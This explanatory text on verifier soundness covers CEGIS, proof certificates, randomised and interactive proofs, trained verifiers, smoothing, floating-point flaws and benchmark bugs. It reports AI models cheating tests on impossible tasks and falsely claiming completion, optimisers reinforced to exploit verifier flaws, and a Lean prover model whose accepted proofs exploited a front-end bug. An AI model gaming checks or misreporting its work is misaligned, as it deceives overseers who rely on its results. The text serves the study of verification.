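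CEGIS replaces one hard search with two easier ones. The full problem is to find a *k* that works for every *x*. The optimiser looks for a *k* that works for a finite list of *x* values, and the verifier looks for an *x* where that *k* fails and adds it to the list. Any *k* that works for every *x* also works for the list, so if the optimiser always picks the smallest *k* that the list allows, as it did here, the accepted answer is also the smallest correct one.

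Counterexamples cannot harm soundness if the verifier is sound. The theorem covers every candidate, including those designed with full knowledge of earlier rejections, so the optimiser has no false acceptance to find. (With a flawed verifier, the same feedback can lead the optimiser to the flaw.) A mistaken counterexample can reduce only quality or completeness. If the verifier wrongly reported a failure at *x* = 4, which is outside the interval, the optimiser would move to *k* = 4, which is larger than necessary but still satisfies the specification.

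### When the loop stops

The loop can run forever. Suppose that whenever a *k* below 3 fails, the verifier returns the point halfway between *k* and 3, which is always a genuine counterexample. It returns 2.5 after *k* = 2, 2.75 after *k* = 2.5, and so on. The optimiser's proposals get closer to 3 but never reach it.

If there are finitely many candidates, the loop must stop, because each round eliminates at least the candidate that failed. For example, if *k* must be a whole number from 1 to 10, there can be at most ten rounds. The loop also stops if there are finitely many inputs, because each counterexample is new. Both arguments assume that the verifier always finishes its check and that the optimiser never proposes a candidate that fails on an earlier counterexample. A language model may violate the second assumption, since it can repeat a mistake it has already been shown.

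Gu and colleagues, whose language model proposed rules for verifying neural networks, give a different argument for termination. They assign each failed rule a cost that measures how badly it violates soundness, and a cost of zero means that the rule is sound. If every refinement lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount *λ*, the number of refinements is at most the starting cost divided by *λ*, rounded up. In their worked example, the starting cost is 0.0230 and *λ* is 0.0001, so the limit is 230 refinements. However, a language model may not lower the cost by that much, or at all. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of attempts and, if none is sound, returns its best unsound rule, marked as a failure. Another program that ignored the mark would use a rule that the verifier had rejected.

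Their results also show why the final check has to be sound. Their solver could not handle the smooth function GELU, so they checked the rule for GELU by hand. The published rule takes the output limits from the two ends of the input range, on the mistaken grounds that GELU is monotonic. GELU is almost 0 at −3, about −0.17 at −0.75, and 0 at 0, so on the range from −3 to 0 those limits exclude values that occur.

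### Controllers that come with a proof

Engineers use CEGIS to design controllers, programs that steer a physical system. The specification often concerns the system's entire future, which nobody can simulate. A suitable function of the system's current state can serve as the certificate, because it turns a claim about all future times into inequalities about single steps or instants.

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. For example, if a system halves its distance *x* from the target at every step, then *V*(*x*) = *x*² works, because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. A *barrier certificate* proves that a system starting in one set of states never enters a second, unsafe set. It has one sign on the starting states and the opposite sign on the unsafe states, and where it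 equals zero, the system moves back towards the safe side.

Cao and colleagues give an example with two state variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Their language model proposed a controller and the barrier

$$B(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2,$$

which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. The verifier then had to prove four things: the controller's commands stay within their limits, *B* is not negative on any starting state, *B* is negative on every unsafe state, and *B* increases over time wherever the system is on the circle. Together these prove safety, since the system could reach the disc only by crossing the circle outwards.

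Automated solvers proved the first three. The fourth involved a cosine, and the solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language-model agent then wrote a proof for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every proof with a small trusted kernel. Its first attempt failed because of a missing lemma name and its second because of a mismatched argument, but the third passed. The agent could write the body of the proof but not change the statement, and an audit rejected any proof that contained placeholders or extra axioms.

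Cao and colleagues also tested how much the content of the feedback matters, by giving the agent three kinds of feedback on 26 failed proof attempts. When it learned only that the proof had failed, it repaired one. With the raw error messages from Lean, it repaired 17. With a structured report of the error's type, its location and what remained to be proved, it repaired 21. The 26 attempts came from systems on which structured feedback had already succeeded at least once. This favours the structured reports, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 1 and 17.

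#### How large are the systems?

Most of the systems verified so far are small. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, only 25 of the 105 systems have five or more state variables. Their pipeline verified 66 of the 80 systems from earlier research and 8 of the 14 high-dimensional ones they constructed themselves. Five earlier tools could together attempt 51 of the systems. They verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues' pipeline verified 40 of the 51 but missed two that the earlier tools had solved.

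Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a neural controller and a neural certificate together and test them on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking task. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, because joint training from a random start often fails. Two of their certificate designs are zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever their weights, so the verifier only has to prove that the certificate decreases. It splits the region into cells and computes an upper bound on the change in each cell. If some cells fail, the counterexamples are added to the training data and joint training resumes. The published algorithm has no limit on the number of rounds, so it may never stop.

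Even if the function decreases throughout a region, a single step could take the system out of that region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore certify only the states where the function is below a threshold. They set the threshold lower than any value the function takes in the surrounding area that one step can reach. A step from a certified state lowers the function, so it cannot land in that area. They also leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease is too slight to verify numerically. As a result, they can guarantee, under further conditions, only that the system ends up near the target, not that it converges to it. Cao and colleagues' benchmark does not allow this neighbourhood to be left out.

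*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop between training and verification. The training loss comes from over-approximations of the network's output on the starting states, its output on the unsafe states, and the rate at which the output changes as the system moves through states where the output is zero. A loss of zero proves that all the barrier conditions hold, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Unless a separate verifier rechecks the result, the trusted base must also include the training code that computes the loss.

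## Verifiers that are right only with high probability

The soundness theorem requires a verifier that never accepts a bad candidate. Many useful verifiers occasionally accept one because they make a quick random check, judge a candidate from a sample of data, or are themselves trained models. Some of these verifiers still support a guarantee almost as strong as the theorem's, while others with an equally low error rate support none.

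### Chance errors and fixed flaws

Suppose a pipeline has to return a prime number. By Fermat's little theorem, if *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*, for every *a* from 1 to *n* − 1. A fast verifier could test this for *a* = 2 alone. Of the 830 composite numbers below 1,000, it would wrongly accept only three: 341, 561 and 645. That is an error rate of 0.4%, but the verifier has a *fixed flaw*, because it accepts 341 every time, and an optimiser that finds 341 can keep returning it.

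The verifier could instead pick *a* at random after it receives the candidate. For 341, only 100 of the 340 possible values of *a* give remainder 1, so one check catches the number with a probability of 71%. Twenty independent checks all miss it about once in 43 billion times. What remains is a *chance error*. Write *r* for the verifier's random choices. Its chance error is at most *s* if, for every input *x*, certificate *c* and candidate *y* that violates the specification,

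$$\Pr_r\,[\,V(x,y,c;r)=1\,] \;\le\; s.$$

This guarantee covers even the worst candidate, so a better search does not raise the probability that any single bad proposal passes. An average error rate, such as the 0.4% above, only limits the share of a particular source's bad candidates that pass, and it need not hold for an optimiser that searches for candidates the verifier will accept.

Random choices don't guarantee a low chance of error. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, a Carmichael number, passes Fermat's test for 320 of its 560 possible values of *a*. Some much larger Carmichael numbers pass for nearly all of their possible values. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of Fermat's, provably rejects every odd composite number for at least three quarters of the possible values of *a*.

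### Freivalds' matrix check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check in 1977 that has such a proof. The optimiser receives two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and returns a matrix *C*, which should be their product. The verifier does the following:

1. It picks a list *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It computes *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*.
3. It accepts if *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

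A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* × *rⱼ* plus terms that do not involve *rⱼ*. Whatever those terms add up to, the total can be zero for at most one of the two values of *rⱼ*. A wrong matrix therefore passes with probability at most ½.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes about three million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million and reduce the probability that a wrong product passes to at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the optimiser makes 1,000 proposals, the probability that any wrong one passes is at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%.

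That total holds even if the optimiser uses all the earlier verdicts to design each proposal, because it cannot predict the next random lists. Forty rounds would keep the total risk below 0.1% for a billion proposals.

The verifier must choose its lists after the candidate is fixed. If *n* is above 20, an optimiser that knew the lists in advance could construct a wrong *C* that passes all 20 rounds, because 20 homogeneous linear equations in more than 20 unknowns always have a non-zero solution. Programmers often start a random number generator from the same seed on every run to make bugs easier to reproduce. Here, that would give the verifier the same lists every time, so a wrong *C* that passed once would always pass. The source of randomness is therefore part of the trusted base.

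### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks randomly chosen questions and the optimiser, here called the prover, answers them. Suppose a customer cannot tell two brands of tea apart, and a tea taster wants to convince the customer that they taste different. For each cup, the customer secretly flips a coin to decide which brand to pour, then asks the taster to name it. If the brands taste the same, the taster can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of naming 20 cups in a row correctly. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the customer that the brands taste different.

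Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) stress in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that this kind of soundness holds for every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. But the prover must not know the questions in advance, just as the matrix optimiser must not know the random lists.

Interaction also widens the range of claims that a fast verifier can check. Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof (the theorem IP = PSPACE). This includes proving that a ReLU network has no input that violates a given property, a claim that may have no short certificate. The verifier runs in polynomial time, but the prover may need an infeasible amount of computation.

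#### Human judgement and limited provers

The theorem applies to computations that someone can write out in full, which excludes those that depend on a person's answers. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that interactive proofs can still work when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change.

Suppose an AI model concludes that a long contract is sound, based on 10,000 predictions of how a lawyer would judge particular points, and the conclusion would still hold if any 5% of them were changed. The model commits to all 10,000 predictions, and a lawyer then checks 90 of them at random. If more than 5% are wrong, the probability that all 90 are right is below 1%. If 5% or fewer are wrong, the conclusion still holds. The full protocol also has to prove that the conclusion follows from the predictions and that the model asked the right questions. If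 a single wrong prediction could reverse the conclusion, spot checks would be unlikely to catch the error, and an earlier impossibility result rules out efficient interactive proofs that cover all computations of this sort.

Some protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* have *statistical* soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Others need far fewer rounds but have only *computational* soundness, which holds against provers limited to polynomial time. With computational soundness, the guarantee again depends on an assumption about the optimiser, but only about its computing power, not its goals.

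### Training models as provers

Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6 and the proof is the pair (−1, 1), because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier checks the sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. It does this without querying the model, and the checks introduce no random error.

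| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The models were almost always right, but many of their correct answers came without a valid proof, so a pipeline using them would have rejected those answers. None of the training methods affected soundness. If a model convinces a verifier with error probability *s* on a share *β* of inputs, it is correct on at least a share *β* − *s* of all inputs. This bound is on the model's average accuracy, while the verifier's soundness applies to the particular answer a user receives.

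Learning to give proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. A fixed model finds the answer, and a second model learns to justify whatever the first one answered.

The reinforcement learning in the third row updated the model only when the verifier accepted its proof. With this verifier, correct proofs are the only way to succeed. If the verifier had a fixed flaw, the same training would reinforce whatever exploited it.

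#### When the verifier is a trained model

Many tasks have no hand-written verifier, so researchers train one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training two models from the GPT-4 family, a prover and a verifier. The prover learns to write convincing solutions to mathematics problems, some deliberately right and others deliberately wrong. The verifier then trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, including ones from earlier provers, and the cycle repeats. Each round can fix flaws in the verifier that the provers have found, but no proof rules out flaws they have missed.

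Asking a trained verifier several times may not help much either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) calculates that, ideally, a false claim that survives one round of questions with probability *q* survives *T* rounds with probability *qᵀ*. For *q* = 0.1 and five rounds, that is one in 100,000. But suppose the 10% is an average, and the verifier lacks the knowledge to notice what is wrong with one false claim in 20. Those claims survive any number of rounds, so about 5% of false claims survive all five, which is 5,000 times the ideal figure.

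*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier guarantee for people questioning language models assumed independent rounds and an idealised verifier. *Trust but Verify* examines only whether its language-model verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice, and doesn't claim formal soundness for the verifier.

A trained verifier's wrong rejections can also lead to false acceptances. *Verify to Amplify* points out that rejecting a good reasoning step may do little immediate harm, but it changes what the generator writes next, and the verifier may then wrongly accept a later step.

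### How selection magnifies a small error rate

A verifier that accepts one bad candidate in 1,000 sounds reliable. But if an optimiser makes 1,000 bad proposals and the verifier's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

After 5,000 bad proposals, the probability that the verifier has accepted at least one is over 99%. Freivalds' check avoids this problem only because extra rounds can make its error probability far smaller than one divided by the number of proposals.

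The chance that an accepted candidate is bad also depends on how many good ones the optimiser proposes. Suppose 0.1% of candidates are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 99,900 |
| Accepted | 90 | 999 |

The verifier classifies 99% of all candidates correctly, but about 92% of those it accepts are bad. If half the candidates were good, only 1.1% of the accepted ones would be bad. A poor optimiser produces fewer answers when the verifier is sound, but with this verifier it also produces worse ones, so users have to trust the optimiser again.

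If the errors are random, the verifier can repeat the check with fresh random choices and accept only candidates that pass every time. After three checks in total, on average about 73 of the 100 good candidates and 0.1 of the bad ones remain. But if the 999 bad candidates passed because of a flaw that is the same in every check, all of them will pass again.

Some tasks have no good candidates, so everything the verifier accepts is bad. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations of AI models on impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished.

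Training against a verifier makes its measured error rate even less informative. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI systems write research, the mistakes that remain after training will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training rewards work that looks right to reviewers.

Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 78% of all the mistakes. If training removes the ones they caught, 4 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers catch only about 25% of those. Their catch rate falls because the mix of mistakes has changed, even though they are as good as before at catching each kind.

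Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that share weights, training data and training methods to make more correlated mistakes than people do.

This argument is persuasive where human approval is the only signal and is systematically wrong. It applies much less to research tasks with a formal check, such as proving a theorem in a proof assistant.

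### Tests on data

Some specifications concern a population, such as a requirement that a classifier fail on at most 1% of future cases. The verifier cannot examine every future case, but it can draw a random sample. If it draws 459 cases and accepts only when the classifier gets all of them right, a classifier that violates the specification passes with probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. This is a chance error, provided the verifier draws the sample after the classifier is fixed.

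If the optimiser proposes 20 classifiers and each has up to a 1% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does so can reach 20%. The standard correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1%, each test can have at most a 0.05% chance of error, which requires 757 cases instead of 459. For 1,000 classifiers, each test requires 1,146 cases. All the classifiers can share the same sample if they were fixed before anyone saw the results.

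#### Why reusing the sample breaks the bound

Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips, so no method can score better than 50% on new questions. The optimiser receives the questions without the answers, and a score for each submission. It answers "yes" to everything, then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After 101 submissions, its classifier scores 100% on the test and still 50% on new questions. Dividing the permitted error by 101 would not help, because the optimiser chose its later candidates using earlier scores. It could have ended at any of 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers, so the correction would have to cover all of them.

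Less informative feedback does less damage. If the verifier returns only "accept" or "reject" and the pipeline stops at the first acceptance, the optimiser receives only rejections until the search ends. Its tenth proposal is whatever it would propose after nine rejections, so the list of proposals does not depend on the sample. The ordinary correction then works even if every test uses the same sample.

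Returning counterexamples to the optimiser is harmless when the verifier is sound, but especially risky when the verifier is right only with high probability. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of all cases, including 23 of the 459 in the sample, and the verifier returns those 23. The optimiser can store the right answers to them in a table. The new classifier then passes the test on the same sample but still fails on about 5% of new cases.

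The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample for every proposal, but 1,000 proposals at 1,146 cases each would need over a million cases. A second remedy, which needs fewer cases, is to let the optimiser use one set of data freely and keep another set for a single final test. A third is the *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. It compares a candidate's score on the optimiser's own data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the first score, which reveals very little about the held-out set. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the held-out data can no longer support the guarantee.

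#### Letting the model's owner do most of the work

Testing takes a lot of work when people have to label the answers. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can leave most of the labelling to a model's owner without trusting the owner. Estimating a failure rate to within a margin *g* requires evaluating roughly 1/*g*² cases, or 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. In the simplest version, the auditor draws the sample, the owner reports a result for every case, and the auditor re-evaluates about 1/*g* = 100 of them at random. If the owner's total is wrong by at least one percentage point, at least 1% of the results must be false. The auditor has a 63% chance of finding one of these with 100 checks, and a 95% chance with 300.

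The auditor runs fewer evaluations, but Couteau and colleagues prove that it still needs about 1/*g*² fresh cases unless both sides can generate the data themselves from agreed random numbers. They also assume that the owner does not change the model once data collection begins.

Honest people may label the same answer differently, particularly on questions of safety or ethics. The method still works if the average disagreement between owner and auditor is less than half the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, the average disagreement must be below 2.5 points.

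### Seldonian algorithms

Philip Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the separation between searching and testing into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states a limit on undesirable behaviour and a permitted failure probability *δ*. The algorithm must then satisfy

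$$\Pr\,[\,\text{the returned solution violates the limit}\,] \;\le\; \delta,$$

where the probability is over the data it happens to receive. It may also answer "no solution found", which never counts as a violation.

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 past cases and wants a model that fails on at most 10% of patients, with *δ* = 5%. A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data at random, for example into 1,200 cases for selection and 800 for the safety test.
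2. Using only the 1,200 cases, it looks for the model that scores best on the user's objective among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It runs that one model on the 800 cases and computes an upper limit on the true failure rate. It returns the model if the limit is at most 10%, and "no solution found" otherwise.

A standard formula for the upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin to the observed failure rate:

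$$\text{observed rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2 \times 800}} \;\approx\; \text{observed rate} + 4.3\%.$$

A model with 40 failures in the 800 cases has an observed rate of 5% and an upper limit of 9.3%, so the algorithm returns it. A model with 56 failures has an observed rate of 7% and an upper limit of 11.3%, so the algorithm returns nothing, although the model's true rate may well be below 10%. Moving more data into the safety test would shrink the margin but leave less for finding a good model.

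The 5% is the probability that a run returns a bad model, not the share of returned models that are bad. If the selection step produced only bad models, every model the algorithm returned would be bad, but at least 95% of runs would return nothing.

A user who gets "no solution found" may change the settings and rerun the algorithm on the same data. After ten such runs, the risk of a bad model can reach 50%, unless the user planned for ten runs and set *δ* to 0.5% in each.

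The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble past ones, and it limits only the average failure rate. Dalrymple would prefer a limit on the probability of harm that holds separately for each starting condition in an infinite family. His programme has nevertheless broadened its scope from proven bounds to include estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only asymptotically, provided the method incorporates adversarial training. An asymptotic guarantee concerns what happens as the computation continues without limit, so it need not bound the error when the computation stops.

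### Randomised smoothing

Like the deterministic methods based on bound propagation, randomised smoothing certifies a neural network's answer against small changes to an image, but its certificates can be wrong with a small stated probability. It builds a new classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify an image *x*, *g* adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* to every colour value and gives the answer that *f* is most likely to return on the noisy image. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it cannot change *g*'s answer if *f* returns that answer on a clear majority of them.

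Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change *g* can tolerate. Let *p_A* be a lower limit on the probability of the most likely answer, and *p_B* an upper limit on the probability of any other. Then *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

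of *x*. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in all the colour values. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*). For *σ* = 0.5 and *p_A* = 0.9, this gives 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof for two answers uses the worst case among all classifiers that return answer A with probability *p_A* on noisy copies of *x*. When the image moves a distance *d*, the probability of A falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so *f* can come from an untrusted optimiser.

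#### Where the failure probability comes from

Nobody can compute *p_A* exactly for a large network, so the verifier runs *f* on many noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower bound on *p_A* that is correct with probability at least 1 − *α*. The certificate then holds with at least the same probability. The verifier draws the noise after the image and the network are fixed, so an incorrect bound is due to chance in the draw.

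Sampling more noisy copies allows a larger certified radius. Suppose *σ* = 0.5, *α* = 0.001, there are two possible answers, and every copy gets the same one. The certified radius is then 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, and 1.91 with 100,000.

The failure probability applies to each image, so if a user certifies 1,000 images at *α* = 0.001, up to one certificate may be wrong on average. The certificate also applies to the ideal classifier *g*, but a deployed system has to estimate *g*'s answer from a finite number of noisy copies of the image, which can introduce a further error.

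#### Results since 2019

The method runs the network without analysing its internal structure, so it works for networks far too large for bound propagation. Cohen and colleagues used it on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered test images correctly, and 49% of test images were both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 0.5. With the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet at full resolution.

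A radius of 1 is small for a photograph. It allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000. These results are not comparable with those for bound propagation, which usually cover changes of up to a fixed amount in every colour value.

At first, *f* had to be trained on noisy images to work well. Later methods pass each noisy image through a denoiser before classifying it. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that this approach works with existing classifiers and keeps the certificate valid. A poor denoiser can reduce the radius or the accuracy, but it cannot invalidate the theorem, because it counts as part of *f*.

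The noise level remained hard to choose, because certifying a large radius needs strong noise, which lowers accuracy at small radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second network choose the noise level for each image. The original theorem assumes the same noise level everywhere, so they proved that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified distance. They use smoothing again to certify that the second network's choice is constant within that distance. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Each certificate may fail with probability at most *α*/2, so the total failure probability is at most *α*, even if the failures are correlated.

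On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the method takes about 60% more computation per image than standard smoothing.

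## Errors in the verifier's own code and arithmetic

A deterministic verifier can have a fixed flaw even if its method has been proved sound. The proof covers the mathematical procedure, but not bugs in the program that implements it or rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Interval addition shows where errors can enter. If *a* lies between 1 and 2 and *b* between 3 and 5, then *a* + *b* lies between 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 5 = 7. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends is sound, but a programmer may still code it wrongly, for example by adding the wrong pair of ends. Correct code must also round each lower end down and each upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact sum. The deployed system, however, computes a rounded sum, which can lie outside that interval.

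### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a neural network verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for the network's outputs on the hardware and software that run it. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

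The main difficulty is the order in which a computer adds numbers. The standard 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \quad \text{but} \quad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

Suppose the verifier adds in the second order. Every step is exact, so it reports the interval [1, 1], which contains the true sum. A deployed network that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Giving the verifier more digits of precision would not help, because it would still get 1.

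Users often don't control the order in which a network's numbers are added. The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues show that if every order is possible, neither interval propagation nor the common linear methods are guaranteed to cover every result. A verifier could look for the order that gives the lowest output, but simple rules such as "largest number first" sometimes miss it, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

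One study tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The test networks were altered versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, each designed to work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when it received images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

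All eight verifiers missed the bad behaviour that depended on precision. All eight caught the easiest of three versions that depended on the order of addition, but missed the hardest. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refinements also caught the middle one. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since no theorem guarantees it.

The hardest version behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so in that case the verifiers failed to rule out a behaviour that was possible but that nobody had observed. All the networks were also built deliberately, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to change so drastically. But the soundness theorem is supposed to hold for a malicious optimiser, which could propose such a network. The verifier's proof may be correct for the network it examined, but the theorem's second premise fails because the user runs a different one.

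Szász and colleagues identify a case in which a practically sound verifier is feasible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed network always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier follows them exactly, interval propagation is sound for that network. The trusted base then includes those settings, and a software update that changes the order of addition invalidates the proof.

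### SoundnessBench

Coding mistakes in a verifier can be hard to detect because often nobody knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a group about vision transformers. No competitor found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by planting the counterexamples themselves. They train each network to give a wrong answer at one chosen point in a perturbation set and to resist attacks in the rest of it. They keep the test case only if much stronger attacks also fail to find the point. These points are hard to find because they lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. In one network with ε = 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. The benchmark has 206 hidden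 counterexamples in 26 small networks, mixed with ordinary test cases so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, giving each verifier 100 seconds per problem. The table shows the number of false proofs. Where a cell has two numbers, each is for a different way of splitting the problem into cases.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
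|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, smaller input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, larger input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No verifier reported a false proof on the other 21 networks, and neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou reported one on any network. This is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, because a verifier that runs out of time reports no proof, true or false. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary problems for one type of network, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

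α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across its input and outputs the mean of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it did not, the library computed wrong bounds without giving a warning. Its developers have since fixed the mistake. Marabou's developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, but the exact cause is unknown.

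VNN-COMP has mostly relied on comparing verifiers' answers to find their mistakes. That comparison would have missed this bug if only these two verifiers had been able to settle the problem, because both would have given the same wrong answer.

### A model trained against the Lean checker

Lean has a small kernel and a much larger *front end*, which translates what the user writes into the kernel's formal language and reports errors. The most discussed false acceptance of recent years came from the front end.

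*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The 7-billion-parameter model apparently solved 13 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, that the 671-billion-parameter model had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as the discovery of a skill, and noted that the smaller model often used an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets.

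Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary on the Lean community's forum, reports that at least three of the proofs were invalid, including two of the smaller model's Putnam solutions. They relied on a flaw in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, which under certain conditions dropped a theorem with an unfinished proof and did not report the gap. The unusual technique helped create those conditions. The kernel never received the theorem, so it never accepted a bad proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. The pipeline had treated the absence of an error message as acceptance.

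Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the flaw when the forum found it. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that the second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected the results, and *LeanTree* (2025) describes a proving environment that bans the offending command by default. Rute also explains that Lean's existing check for which axioms a theorem uses would have exposed the problem, because it would have reported that no such theorem exists. Rerunning the kernel on the compiled file would not have been enough, he explains, because the kernel cannot reject a theorem that is missing from the file.

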